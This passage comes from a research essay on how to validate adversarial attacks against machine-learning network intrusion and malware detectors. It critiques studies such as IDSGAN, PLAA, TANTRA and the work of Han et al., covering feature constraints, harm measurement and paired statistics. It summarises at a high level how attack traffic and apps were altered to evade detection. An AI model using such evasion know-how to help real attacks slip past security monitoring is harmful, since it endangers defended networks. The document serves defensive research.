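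Carlini and Wagner's attack stays closest to the originals and produces a low share of invalid samples, but this supports the argument from similarity less than it first appears to, because the filter's rounding can undo small changes. If an attack moves a yes/no feature from 1 to 1.01, the filter restores it to 1. A change that small is far more likely to make a sample invalid when features must satisfy an exact relation.

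*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from botnet detection, where the features include the number of connections, the total bytes and the bytes per connection. The total must equal the product of the other two. A flow record with 10 connections of 500 bytes each has a total of 5,000 bytes. Raising all three features by 1% gives 10.1 connections of 505 bytes each, which multiply to 5,100.5 bytes, but the total is now 5,050.

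FENCE is an attack designed to respect the constraints that relate features to each other. It finds the most influential feature, changes it, and then updates every feature connected to it. In a comparison with PGD, all the FENCE samples satisfied these constraints, while none of the PGD samples did.

The valid samples were also farther from the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each sample had moved by the distance from its original to the nearest benign flow that the detector classified correctly. On data from three botnets, the averages were:

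| Botnet | PGD, all invalid | FENCE, all within the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.13 | 0.54 |

A researcher who chose the samples closest to the original attacks would generally have chosen PGD's, none of which could exist. PGD's changes were small partly because Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped it as soon as a flow fooled the detector. FENCE had to change more features to keep each flow consistent.

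Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that satisfying the constraints is necessary for realism but not sufficient, because real traffic has more restrictions than its features can express. They still classify FENCE as realistic because it is meant to ensure that each altered vector corresponds to raw traffic. Their botnet experiment used only feature vectors, so it doesn't show whether an altered botnet would still work.

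### Freezing the "functional" features

Many researchers try to preserve an attack's function by leaving certain features unchanged. Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, applied this method to NSL-KDD, whose features fall into four groups:

- Intrinsic features describe the connection itself, such as its protocol.
- Content features describe what happened inside it, such as failed logins.
- Time-based features summarise connections to the same host or service in the past two seconds.
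- Host-based features do the same for the past 100 connections.

For each class of attack, Lin and colleagues called some groups of features "functional" and froze them. In denial-of-service attacks, they froze the intrinsic and time-based features and let their generator change the content and host-based ones. Each of seven classifiers detected between 73% and 85% of the original attacks, but none detected more than 1.56% of the altered ones. When Lin and colleagues also froze some of the content and host-based features, detection rose to between 0.62% and 70.97%, depending on the classifier, and most classifiers regained much of their ability to detect the attacks.

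Freezing features protects more than a distribution match does, because each attack keeps its own recorded values for them. If the right features are frozen, a flood keeps its high number of recent connections. But the frozen and free features describe the same traffic, so changing the free ones can contradict the frozen ones. Suppose a flood makes 200 connections to one host in two seconds and all of them fail. The host-based error rate covers the past 100 connections, which all fall within those two seconds, so it must be 100%. The generator can still set it to 10%, which describes traffic that cannot exist. It could also add a successful login to a connection whose frozen features show that it was never completed.

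The choice of functional features is also open to doubt. Lin and colleagues took theirs from a study of how to construct features for intrusion detection, not of what makes an attack work. *SIGMA* (2019) relied on a statistical analysis of its data sets and on earlier analysis by a data set's creators. Such analysis can find features that distinguish attacks from normal traffic, but those features may not contribute to the harm. *Using EBGAN for Anomaly Intrusion Detection* (2022) adopted the same feature groups as Lin and colleagues and stated that traffic loses its attack function once its functional features change.

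Zolbayar and colleagues object that the important features of an attack can vary from one network to another. They also tested IDSGAN under stricter rules, counting an attack as successful when the detector's label changed from malicious to benign.

| Rules | AdvGAN | IDSGAN | NIDSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All constraints | 0% | 19% | 96% |

AdvGAN, which comes from image recognition, also trains its generator against a discriminator so that altered samples resemble the originals. This resemblance did not help once Zolbayar and colleagues enforced the rules of network traffic. However, the comparison favours NIDSGAN because they chose the constraints and designed NIDSGAN to satisfy them.

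NIDSGAN has weaknesses similar to IDSGAN's. It also freezes features according to the type of attack and limits the others to the range seen for that type. Limiting each feature separately can't rule out every impossible combination, such as a shortest gap that exceeds the longest. Neither team sent the altered attacks over a network. Zolbayar and colleagues left this to future work, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not implemented their attacks in raw traffic.

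### How far did PLAA's attacks depart from the originals?

PLAA, a system by You and colleagues, avoids many contradictions between features by altering packets instead of the summary of a flow. It goes through a malicious flow one packet at a time and can pad the header or content, set additional flags, and change the gap before the packet. It then recomputes the flow's features, so the average packet length, for example, always agrees with the total. During training, PLAA earns a reward for making the flow look benign to the detector and a penalty for moving away from the original attack's rate and packet lengths.

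You and colleagues argue that similarity to the original matters less for malicious traffic than following protocol rules. Yet they use similarity to judge whether an attack has kept its purpose. They score each altered attack by its average relative change in three respects: packet length (header and content), the time between packets, and rate. For timing, the score is

time score = average of |altered gap − original gap| / original gap

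A score of 0.5 means that the gaps changed by 50% on average. You and colleagues report scores for altered attacks that evaded each of six detectors. Averaged over the detectors, the results are:

| Attack | Length | Timing | Rate | Detected attacks that evaded after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | 28% | 7% | 46% | 91% |
| Probe (network scanning) | 56% | 60% | 32% | 92% |
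| Brute force (password guessing) | 46% | 24% | 55% | 93% |
| Generic (attacks on passwords) | 41% | 42% | 29% | 93% |
| Fuzzers (random requests) | 18% | 14% | 19% | 94% |

Probe attacks differed most from the originals in length and timing, and brute-force attacks differed most in rate. Fuzzers changed least overall, though slow denial-of-service attacks changed less in timing.

None of these scores measures harm, and two attacks with the same score can lose different amounts of effectiveness. You et al. suggest that brute-force attacks evaded detection partly by slowing down. An attack that sends guesses at half the rate tests half as many passwords in an hour, so it is less effective. A scan that takes 60% longer can still find every open port, so the largest timing score in the table may matter little.

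Even the smallest score could correspond to a change that stops an attack from working. If a slow denial-of-service attack waits 29 seconds between packets, making the wait 7% longer brings it to about 31 seconds. A server with a 30-second limit would close the connection before the next packet arrived.

You et al. are more concerned about the slow attack's rate, which rose because PLAA only adds bytes to packets. They say this conflicts with the attack's low-rate nature. But padding alone doesn't stop a packet from keeping a connection open, so the higher rate could make the attack more noticeable without making it less harmful. Padding is a greater risk for password guessing, because extra bytes inside the password field would make every guess wrong. The three scores can't distinguish that failure from padding that leaves the guesses intact.

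There is therefore good reason to think that PLAA produces consistent flows, but the claim that it preserves the attacks' purpose rests on similarity scores and assumptions about each attack. You et al. did not measure the effect on a target. They acknowledge that their evaluation relies heavily on data sets, and they plan to use real malicious traffic.

### Similarity as a first screen

Similarity is still useful for quickly discarding implausible samples before slower tests. Realistic samples can take a long time to produce. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiments, an attack that altered real Windows files took an average of 45.3 seconds per sample, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD's changes to features. Checking packet lengths and timing against the original attack takes almost no time, and it can flag samples that probably no longer work, such as a flood that sends a hundredth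 as many packets as before.

Large departures are worth investigating even if they turn out to be harmless. From PLAA's scores, a researcher would know to check the timing of its scans and the rate of its password guessing. Scores for individual attacks are more useful here than a comparison of whole collections because they show which samples to examine.

Explicit rules make the screen stronger, and enforcing them doesn't have to make the data less similar to real data. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) tested generators of tabular data. One of them, WGAN, broke at least one constraint in 22.8% of its samples on one data set and in all of them on another. Building the constraints into the generators eliminated the violations and brought the samples closer to the real data.

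Software can now find many of the rules that a researcher would otherwise have to supply. Hè and colleagues' system, NetNomos, searches real traffic for relations that hold in every example, then uses a language model to remove those that look coincidental. But it can't learn rules about quantities missing from the data. For example, a record of Slowloris flows contains the gaps between packets but usually not the server's time limit, so a researcher has to get that limit from the server's settings.

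## What further checks does validation need?

Once a similarity screen has discarded the least plausible samples, a researcher still has to show that the rest exist as real traffic or files, do harm and evade detection. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. **Name the claim and the reference set.** Otherwise a match with the original attacks can pass for evidence of stealth, or a match with normal data for evidence of harm.
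2. **Produce the real packets, file or signal, and extract its features again.** This catches feature vectors that no real object has, and changes that vanish when software saves or sends the object.
3. **Run the object in an isolated test environment and measure its effect.** This catches attacks that no longer work.
4. **Record the detector's answer to each original and to its altered version.** This catches attacks that the detector already missed.
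5. **Test detectors that played no part in generating the samples, and any second monitor.** This catches evasion that depends on the quirks of one detector.

The claim should also specify the detector's threshold and the result that would count as failure. In *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019) set each detector's threshold so that 10% of normal traffic raised an alarm. Few operators could cope with so many false alarms, so the study's results may not hold at thresholds used in practice. If the claim is only that two distributions are close, the researcher needs an equivalence test.

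### Producing the real object

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements for altered objects and recommend defining all of them when designing a study:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can actually make. An attacker may be able to add code to a program without removing any, or to delay packets without editing the victim's replies.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object passes a chosen set of tests showing that it still behaves as the original did.
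- **Plausibility** means that a person inspecting the object would take it for an ordinary one. This usually needs human judgement, and some researchers have surveyed software developers.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the alteration survives any cleaning before the detector reads the object, such as compression or noise filtering. In the extended version of the paper, Pierazzi and colleagues list "absent artifacts" in its place.

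Pierazzi and colleagues applied these requirements to Android malware, adding code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They argued that the malicious functions survived because the added code never runs. They also installed and started each altered app on an emulator, which they call a smoke test because it shows that the app starts but doesn't exercise everything it can do. To check plausibility, they compared summary statistics of the altered apps with those of harmless apps. The vast majority of altered apps fell within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps. They treat this comparison as a rough check, not as proof of realism.

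Producing the object matters because a change chosen in feature space rarely arrives alone. Suppose a search starts from an original with features x and chooses a change δ. The finished object then has the features

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. In a program, for example, a new call to a system function needs valid parameters and other code that it depends on, and these bring features of their own. Nobody chose η to fool the detector, so it can raise the anomaly score as easily as lower it.

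Network flows have side effects too. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the average gap between packets equals the flow's duration divided by one less than the number of packets. For example, an invented flow of 11 packets, each 200 bytes long, spread over 10 seconds has an average gap of 1 second. Suppose a feature-space search finds that the detector would miss this flow if only the average gap changed, to 0.5 seconds. No such flow can exist, because the gap can't change unless the duration or the number of packets does. One way to get the shorter gap is to send ten more packets, here of 60 bytes each, in the same 10 seconds, which also changes the packet count and the average packet size.

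| Feature | Original flow | Vector from the search | Real flow with the shorter gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Packets | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| Average gap | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total bytes | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,800 |
| Average packet length | 200 bytes | 200 bytes | 133 bytes |
| Packets per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The detector's score for the vector in the third column is weak evidence of its score for the flow in the fourth. If short packets or high rates raise the score, the real flow may even look more anomalous than the original. The researcher therefore has to extract the features again from the finished object, after saving or sending it. Bunzel and Siwakoti's timing changes would have failed this check, because most of them disappeared when the traffic was saved to a file.

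### Measuring the harm

A test environment should contain a target that the attack can affect, and the researcher should measure the effect on that target. For a denial-of-service attack, the researcher could measure the share of legitimate requests that a server fails to answer with no attack, with the original attack and with the altered one. If the original attack has no effect in the test environment, the researcher can't tell whether the alteration removed the effect. The list in You et al. of what different attacks need helps in choosing the measurements. For instance, password guessing needs a high rate and intact content, while SQL injection, which sends malicious requests to a database, needs only intact content.

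Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) made one of the more careful attempts at validation in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. They changed the timing of recorded attack packets and added extra packets, then replayed the original and altered traffic in virtual machines and containers (lightweight isolated environments). They considered the attack's effect on the target, the attacker's actions and the attack's speed separately.

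| Attack | Effect on the target | Attacker's actions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 8 open devices found, unchanged | 8,500 scans, unchanged | 0.80 s → 2.36 s |
| Port scan | 3 open ports found, unchanged | 4,810 scans, unchanged | 6.55 s → 26.89 s |
| Password guessing | not measured | 60 attempts, unchanged | 2.83 s → 11.26 s |
| Fuzzing (malformed or random input) | not measured | 5,353 packets, unchanged | 3.81 s → 2.90 s |
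| SSDP denial of service | not measured | bandwidth down 39% | see bandwidth |
| Distributed denial of service | not measured | 107 → 68 Mbps | see bandwidth |

Han and colleagues conclude that the effect stayed the same in all six cases, but they measured it in only two. For the other four, they argue that the same actions generally produce the same result. This is convincing for password guessing, because whether 60 guesses find the password doesn't depend on how long they take, provided they all arrive and the server doesn't limit guesses by time.

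The argument that an altered attack still works is much weaker for denial of service, where the alterations changed the attack's actions themselves. A server that fails at 80 Mbps would go down under the original 107 Mbps but survive the altered 68 Mbps. Han and colleagues had no specific information about the original targets, so they could not simulate the attack's effect on them. They could still have attacked a server of known capacity, which would have tested a narrower claim.

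For an induced false alarm, the researcher has to confirm that the altered input is still harmless and then measure the burden the alarms create. Ahsan and Liu measured this burden by simulating an alert queue.

### Controls for the detector's answer

If a detector misses 90% of the altered attacks, the alteration may have caused all of those misses or none of them. Three controls help to tell which.

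Unaltered samples should go through the same software as the altered ones, including any unpacking, rebuilding, saving and replaying. If the detector misses more of them after this processing than before, the processing itself has changed the detector's results. Running each unaltered sample twice also shows how often the result changes by chance, for example because a network delay moves a score across the threshold.

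**The miss rate before the attack** shows how many samples the detector would have missed anyway. The attack in *TANTRA* (Sharon, Berend and colleagues, 2021) changes the gaps between malicious packets to resemble those in normal traffic, and its reported average success rate is 99.99%. This is apparently the share of malicious traffic that the detectors missed after the alteration. But one of the three detectors, an isolation forest (which scores inputs by how easily random splits separate them from the rest), caught only 0.83% of the unaltered traffic from Mirai, a botnet of infected devices. By the same measure, Mirai's success rate against this detector was already 99.17% before the alteration.

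The average detection rate across the three detectors and eight attacks was about 61% before alteration. TANTRA greatly reduced detection, but unaltered attacks would already have scored about 39% on its measure of success.

Pierazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by altering only malware that the classifier had caught. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in their test set, the standard classifier caught 5,330 and missed 10.5%, while a version hardened against attack caught 4,108 and missed 31.0%. But this design can't reveal cases where the classifier misses the original app and catches the altered one. Any chance variation in the classifier's answers also counts as evasion.

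**Random changes of equal size** show whether an attack's method for choosing changes contributes anything. Han and colleagues compared their attack with random packet duplication and random timing changes, under the same limits on added packets and time. They also ran an adapted version of Hashemi and colleagues' attack, which relies on the detector's scores. The table shows the percentage fall in the number of malicious botnet packets detected after alteration. All six detectors used the same packet-level features.

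| Detector | Random duplicates | Random timing | Hashemi's attack | Han's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune's autoencoders | 0.20% | 63.28% | 94.98% | 99.42% |
| Logistic regression | 0.67% | 14.96% | 50.17% | 54.74% |
| Decision tree | 0.61% | 14.36% | 49.13% | 60.36% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82% | 9.10% | 32.59% | 40.31% |
| Neural network | 0.87% | 4.72% | 10.59% | 45.15% |
| Isolation forest | 0.76% | 0.16% | 0.52% | 33.63% |

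Random timing alone produced nearly two-thirds of the reported 99.42% evasion rate against Kitsune. Han and colleagues' method added 36 percentage points, a large improvement but much less than the full rate. Against the isolation forest, random changes produced almost no evasion, so nearly all of the 33.63% came from the method.

### Detectors that the attack did not target

Testing against one detector isn't enough. In the same table, the evasion rate of Han and colleagues' attack ranges from 33.63% to 99.42% depending on the detector, even though the attack doesn't use the target detector's scores. The detector's input features also affect the rate. When Kitsune's autoencoders received features of whole flows instead of packets, evasion on the botnet traffic fell from 99.42% to 38.89%.

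A detector also influences generation if the researcher uses it to choose the attack's settings. Sharon and colleagues describe TANTRA as needing no knowledge of the detector, but they compared several settings on the detectors and attacks in their evaluation before recommending one. A fair test of the chosen setting would use new detectors and recordings.

Their work on defences also tested the altered traffic against a second monitor. They trained classifiers on normal traffic and three altered attacks, then tested them on a fourth. One simple classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, caught all of the altered man-in-the-middle and SSDP flood traffic with no false alarms, but none of the altered wiretap or fuzzing traffic. Such all-or-nothing results may depend on peculiarities of the four recordings, but they show that traffic can evade the original detectors and still be easy to recognise.

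A new detector trained on the finished samples is the most demanding version of this check, and amounts to a classifier two-sample test.

### A single success rate

The checks have to apply to the same samples. Consider an invented study that generates 1,000 candidates from 1,000 working attacks:

| Stage | Candidates left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
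| Generated | 1,000 | | 100% |
| Pass the similarity screen | 900 | 90.0% | 90% |
| Are valid real objects | 620 | 68.9% | 62% |
| Still work | 400 | 64.5% | 40% |
| Evade the detector | 250 | 62.5% | 25% |

This evidence supports a success rate of 25%. The 90% figure describes only the screen, and the 62.5% figure applies only to attacks that still work. With 1,000 independent candidates, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 22% to 28%.

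The similarity screen may also have rejected some attacks that work. Without testing any of the 100 rejected candidates, the researcher can't rule out a success rate as high as 35% in this collection. Testing a few dozen of them, chosen at random, would show whether the screen is discarding working attacks.

The percentages in the third column multiply to 25% because each one is calculated only from candidates that passed every earlier stage. Rates from separate tests don't combine this way. Suppose the researcher tests all 1,000 candidates and finds that only the same 400 work and that 700, including broken ones, evade the detector. Multiplying 40% by 70% gives 28%, but from those rates alone, the share that both work and evade could be anywhere from 10%, if the groups overlap as little as possible, to 40%, if every working attack evades.

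Multiplying the two rates would be right only if working and evading were independent, which is doubtful because a large change is more likely both to fool the detector and to break the attack. In this example, 75% of the broken candidates evade the detector, compared with 62.5% of the working ones.

A success rate should also count attempts that fail while the adversarial examples are being produced. Pierazzi and colleagues report that 100% of their successfully altered apps evaded the classifier, but this excludes apps on which their modification software crashed. They attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype, not to a flaw in the method. The figure therefore measures how well the method works in principle. A success rate for the whole process would have to count the crashes as failures.

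### Reporting a paired change

The 250 evading attacks may include some that the detector missed before the alteration. To find out, the researcher compares the two answers for each of the 400 attacks that still work. Suppose the results are:

| | Caught after | Missed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 140 | 220 | 360 |
| Missed before | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 250 | 400 |

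The detection rate falls from 90% to 37.5%, a drop of 52.5 percentage points. Only the pairs with different answers contribute to the drop. Let b be the number that went from caught to missed, c the number that went from missed to caught, and n the number of pairs. Then

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With b = 220, c = 10 and n = 400, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. The approximate 95% confidence interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 47.1 to 57.9 points.

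This interval covers only attacks that still worked after alteration, so it leaves out the attacker's losses from breaking the others. A second comparison covers all 1,000 attacks. If the detector missed 100 of the original attacks, the attacker began with 100 that both worked and evaded detection. After alteration, 30 of these still do both, and 220 others now do too. The attacker has gained 220 and lost 70, a net gain of 150, or 15 percentage points. The same formula gives an interval of 11.8 to 18.2 points. The study therefore supports a success rate of 25% and an improvement of about 15 points over leaving the attacks unaltered.

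Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent. Network studies often break this assumption because one attack can produce thousands of packets. Han and colleagues' botnet test contained 8,079 malicious packets from a single traffic set, and treating them as 8,079 separate attacks would make the confidence interval far too narrow. If the 400 attacks in the example were ten variants each of 40 originals, and all variants of an original gave the same result, the interval would be about three times as wide, roughly 36 to 69 points. The usual remedy is to estimate the interval by resampling whole attacks or recordings instead of individual packets.

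### How far published studies go

Some studies go well beyond altering feature vectors. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT*, for example, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2025) altered the timing, size and protocol layer of packets, rebuilt the traffic and replayed it in containers. But none of the four studies below measured harm and evasion together for all its attacks.

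| Study | What it generated | Sent or replayed? | Measured as harm | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Altered packets for Kitsune; only altered features for two flow-based detectors | No, scored offline | Nothing | Whether any attack still works; whether real flows can have the chosen features |
| Han and colleagues | Altered packets for six attacks | Replayed in virtual machines and containers | Effect on the target for two attacks; actions, time or bandwidth for the rest | Effect of the other four; evasion over a live connection |
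| Sharon and colleagues | Altered packet timing for eight attacks | One attack sent over a live connection past one detector | Nothing | Effect of every attack; live evasion by the other seven |
| Yao and colleagues | Altered packets for six attacks, plus two in a later test | Replayed in containers | Packet sizes and duration, reported for fuzzing | Effect on a target |

Under Hashemi and colleagues' strict definition, an altered attack succeeds only if it carries out its original purpose effectively, obeys the network protocols and escapes detection. They measured only detection, and argued that the kinds of change they allowed ensured the other two conditions.

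Kitsune's average detection rate fell from 43.6% to 16.6%. For the two flow-based detectors it fell from 60.8% to 35.2% and from 49.3% to 35.7%, but these results are for feature vectors. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vectors may not match any real sequence of packets, and they leave a tool for building the packets to future work. Scoring recorded traffic offline is also limited because the victim's recorded replies don't adapt to the altered attack.

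Sharon and colleagues criticise Han and colleagues' attack because it prepares all its traffic in advance and so can't respond to the target. In a live test of their own attack, TANTRA, a proxy sent altered man-in-the-middle traffic packet by packet, and the Kitsune detector raised no alarm. The anomaly score rose slightly partway through, possibly because of network delays and responses. An attack that stayed below the alarm threshold by a smaller margin offline could have failed live.

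The live test does not measure harm. Sharon and colleagues argue that the attacks still work because TANTRA leaves the contents of every packet unchanged. That is reasonable for an attack that depends on what it sends, but giving an SSDP flood the timing of normal traffic could make it harmless even if the packet contents stay the same.

Yao and colleagues report that their altered fuzzing traffic took 22.56 seconds instead of 23.95 and conclude that it "basically retains" its malicious function. Duration is weak evidence of that, since a broken attack can take just as long. Their method can also switch packets between TCP and UDP, which could break the exchange that an attack relies on. They concede that altering ransomware and backdoor traffic risks invalidating the attack, yet they report an average evasion rate of 69.18% for ransomware and no test of whether the altered attacks still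 work.

They also rely on similarity. They name the KS statistic as their measure of similarity, but compare the cumulative curves for packet length and timing by eye and describe the altered traffic as having "high fidelity". Later they acknowledge that a monitor based on statistics or on patterns over time might still flag the traffic. Testing the traffic against one such monitor would have been more informative than comparing the curves.

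### Cost and safety

The full procedure takes time. Altering one Android app usually took Pierazzi and colleagues less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000. But running every configuration took about a month, so they split their data into training and test sets only once. Hashemi and colleagues altered only the first 25,000 packets or 5,000 flows of each attack because the computation was slow.

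To save time, testing a random sample is usually better than testing only the start of an attack, which may differ from the rest. About 385 independent candidates are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points, and about 100 to within 10. For a detector that uses earlier packets, the researcher can sample stretches of traffic instead.

Researchers can also save time by running the detector before the harm test, which doesn't change how many candidates pass both. In the invented study, suppose 415 of the 620 valid candidates evade the detector. Researchers would then test 415 for harm instead of 620, and 250 would still pass. The drawback is that they wouldn't learn how many of the 205 detected candidates still work, so they couldn't fill in the paired table. The detector should also score the traffic from the harm test, in case running the attack changes the features.

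The samples that pass are working attacks, so the test network should have no route to outside systems. The researcher should own every machine on it and restore each one from a clean copy between runs. If the real effect would be too dangerous, the researcher can replace it with a harmless one, such as writing a marker file, as long as the original and altered versions contain the same replacement. The result then applies to the mechanism that delivers the attack, not to the damage. Publication also needs care. Han and colleagues released their traffic-altering code publicly, while Pierazzi and colleagues shared theirs with other researchers on request.

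### What a feature-space study may still claim

Many researchers can't build real traffic or files, but their results can still be useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some change in feature space fools the detector and obeys the domain's rules. Proving that no such change exists for a given input would therefore show that no real alteration of it could fool the detector. A failed search for such a change is weaker evidence, because a better search might succeed.

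A successful change in feature space guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change by altering the real object. In most security settings, side effects prevent this.

Feature-space studies can also mislead about how hard an attack would be. Every app that Pierazzi and colleagues successfully altered evaded the hardened Android classifier, just as with the standard one, even though the hardened classifier forces an attacker to change more features. The added code left the apps' overall statistics much the same in both cases. Han and colleagues did find a strong correlation, 0.87, between distance in feature space and the extra time and packets that their alterations needed. But they kept only the runs in which the altered traffic got at least 70% of the way to its target, so the figure leaves out the hardest changes.

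A feature-space study can therefore report the share of altered feature vectors that a detector misclassified under stated rules and at a stated threshold. Researchers can use this result to find weaknesses in the model or to choose candidates for a full test, but it doesn't establish what proportion of attacks would get through.
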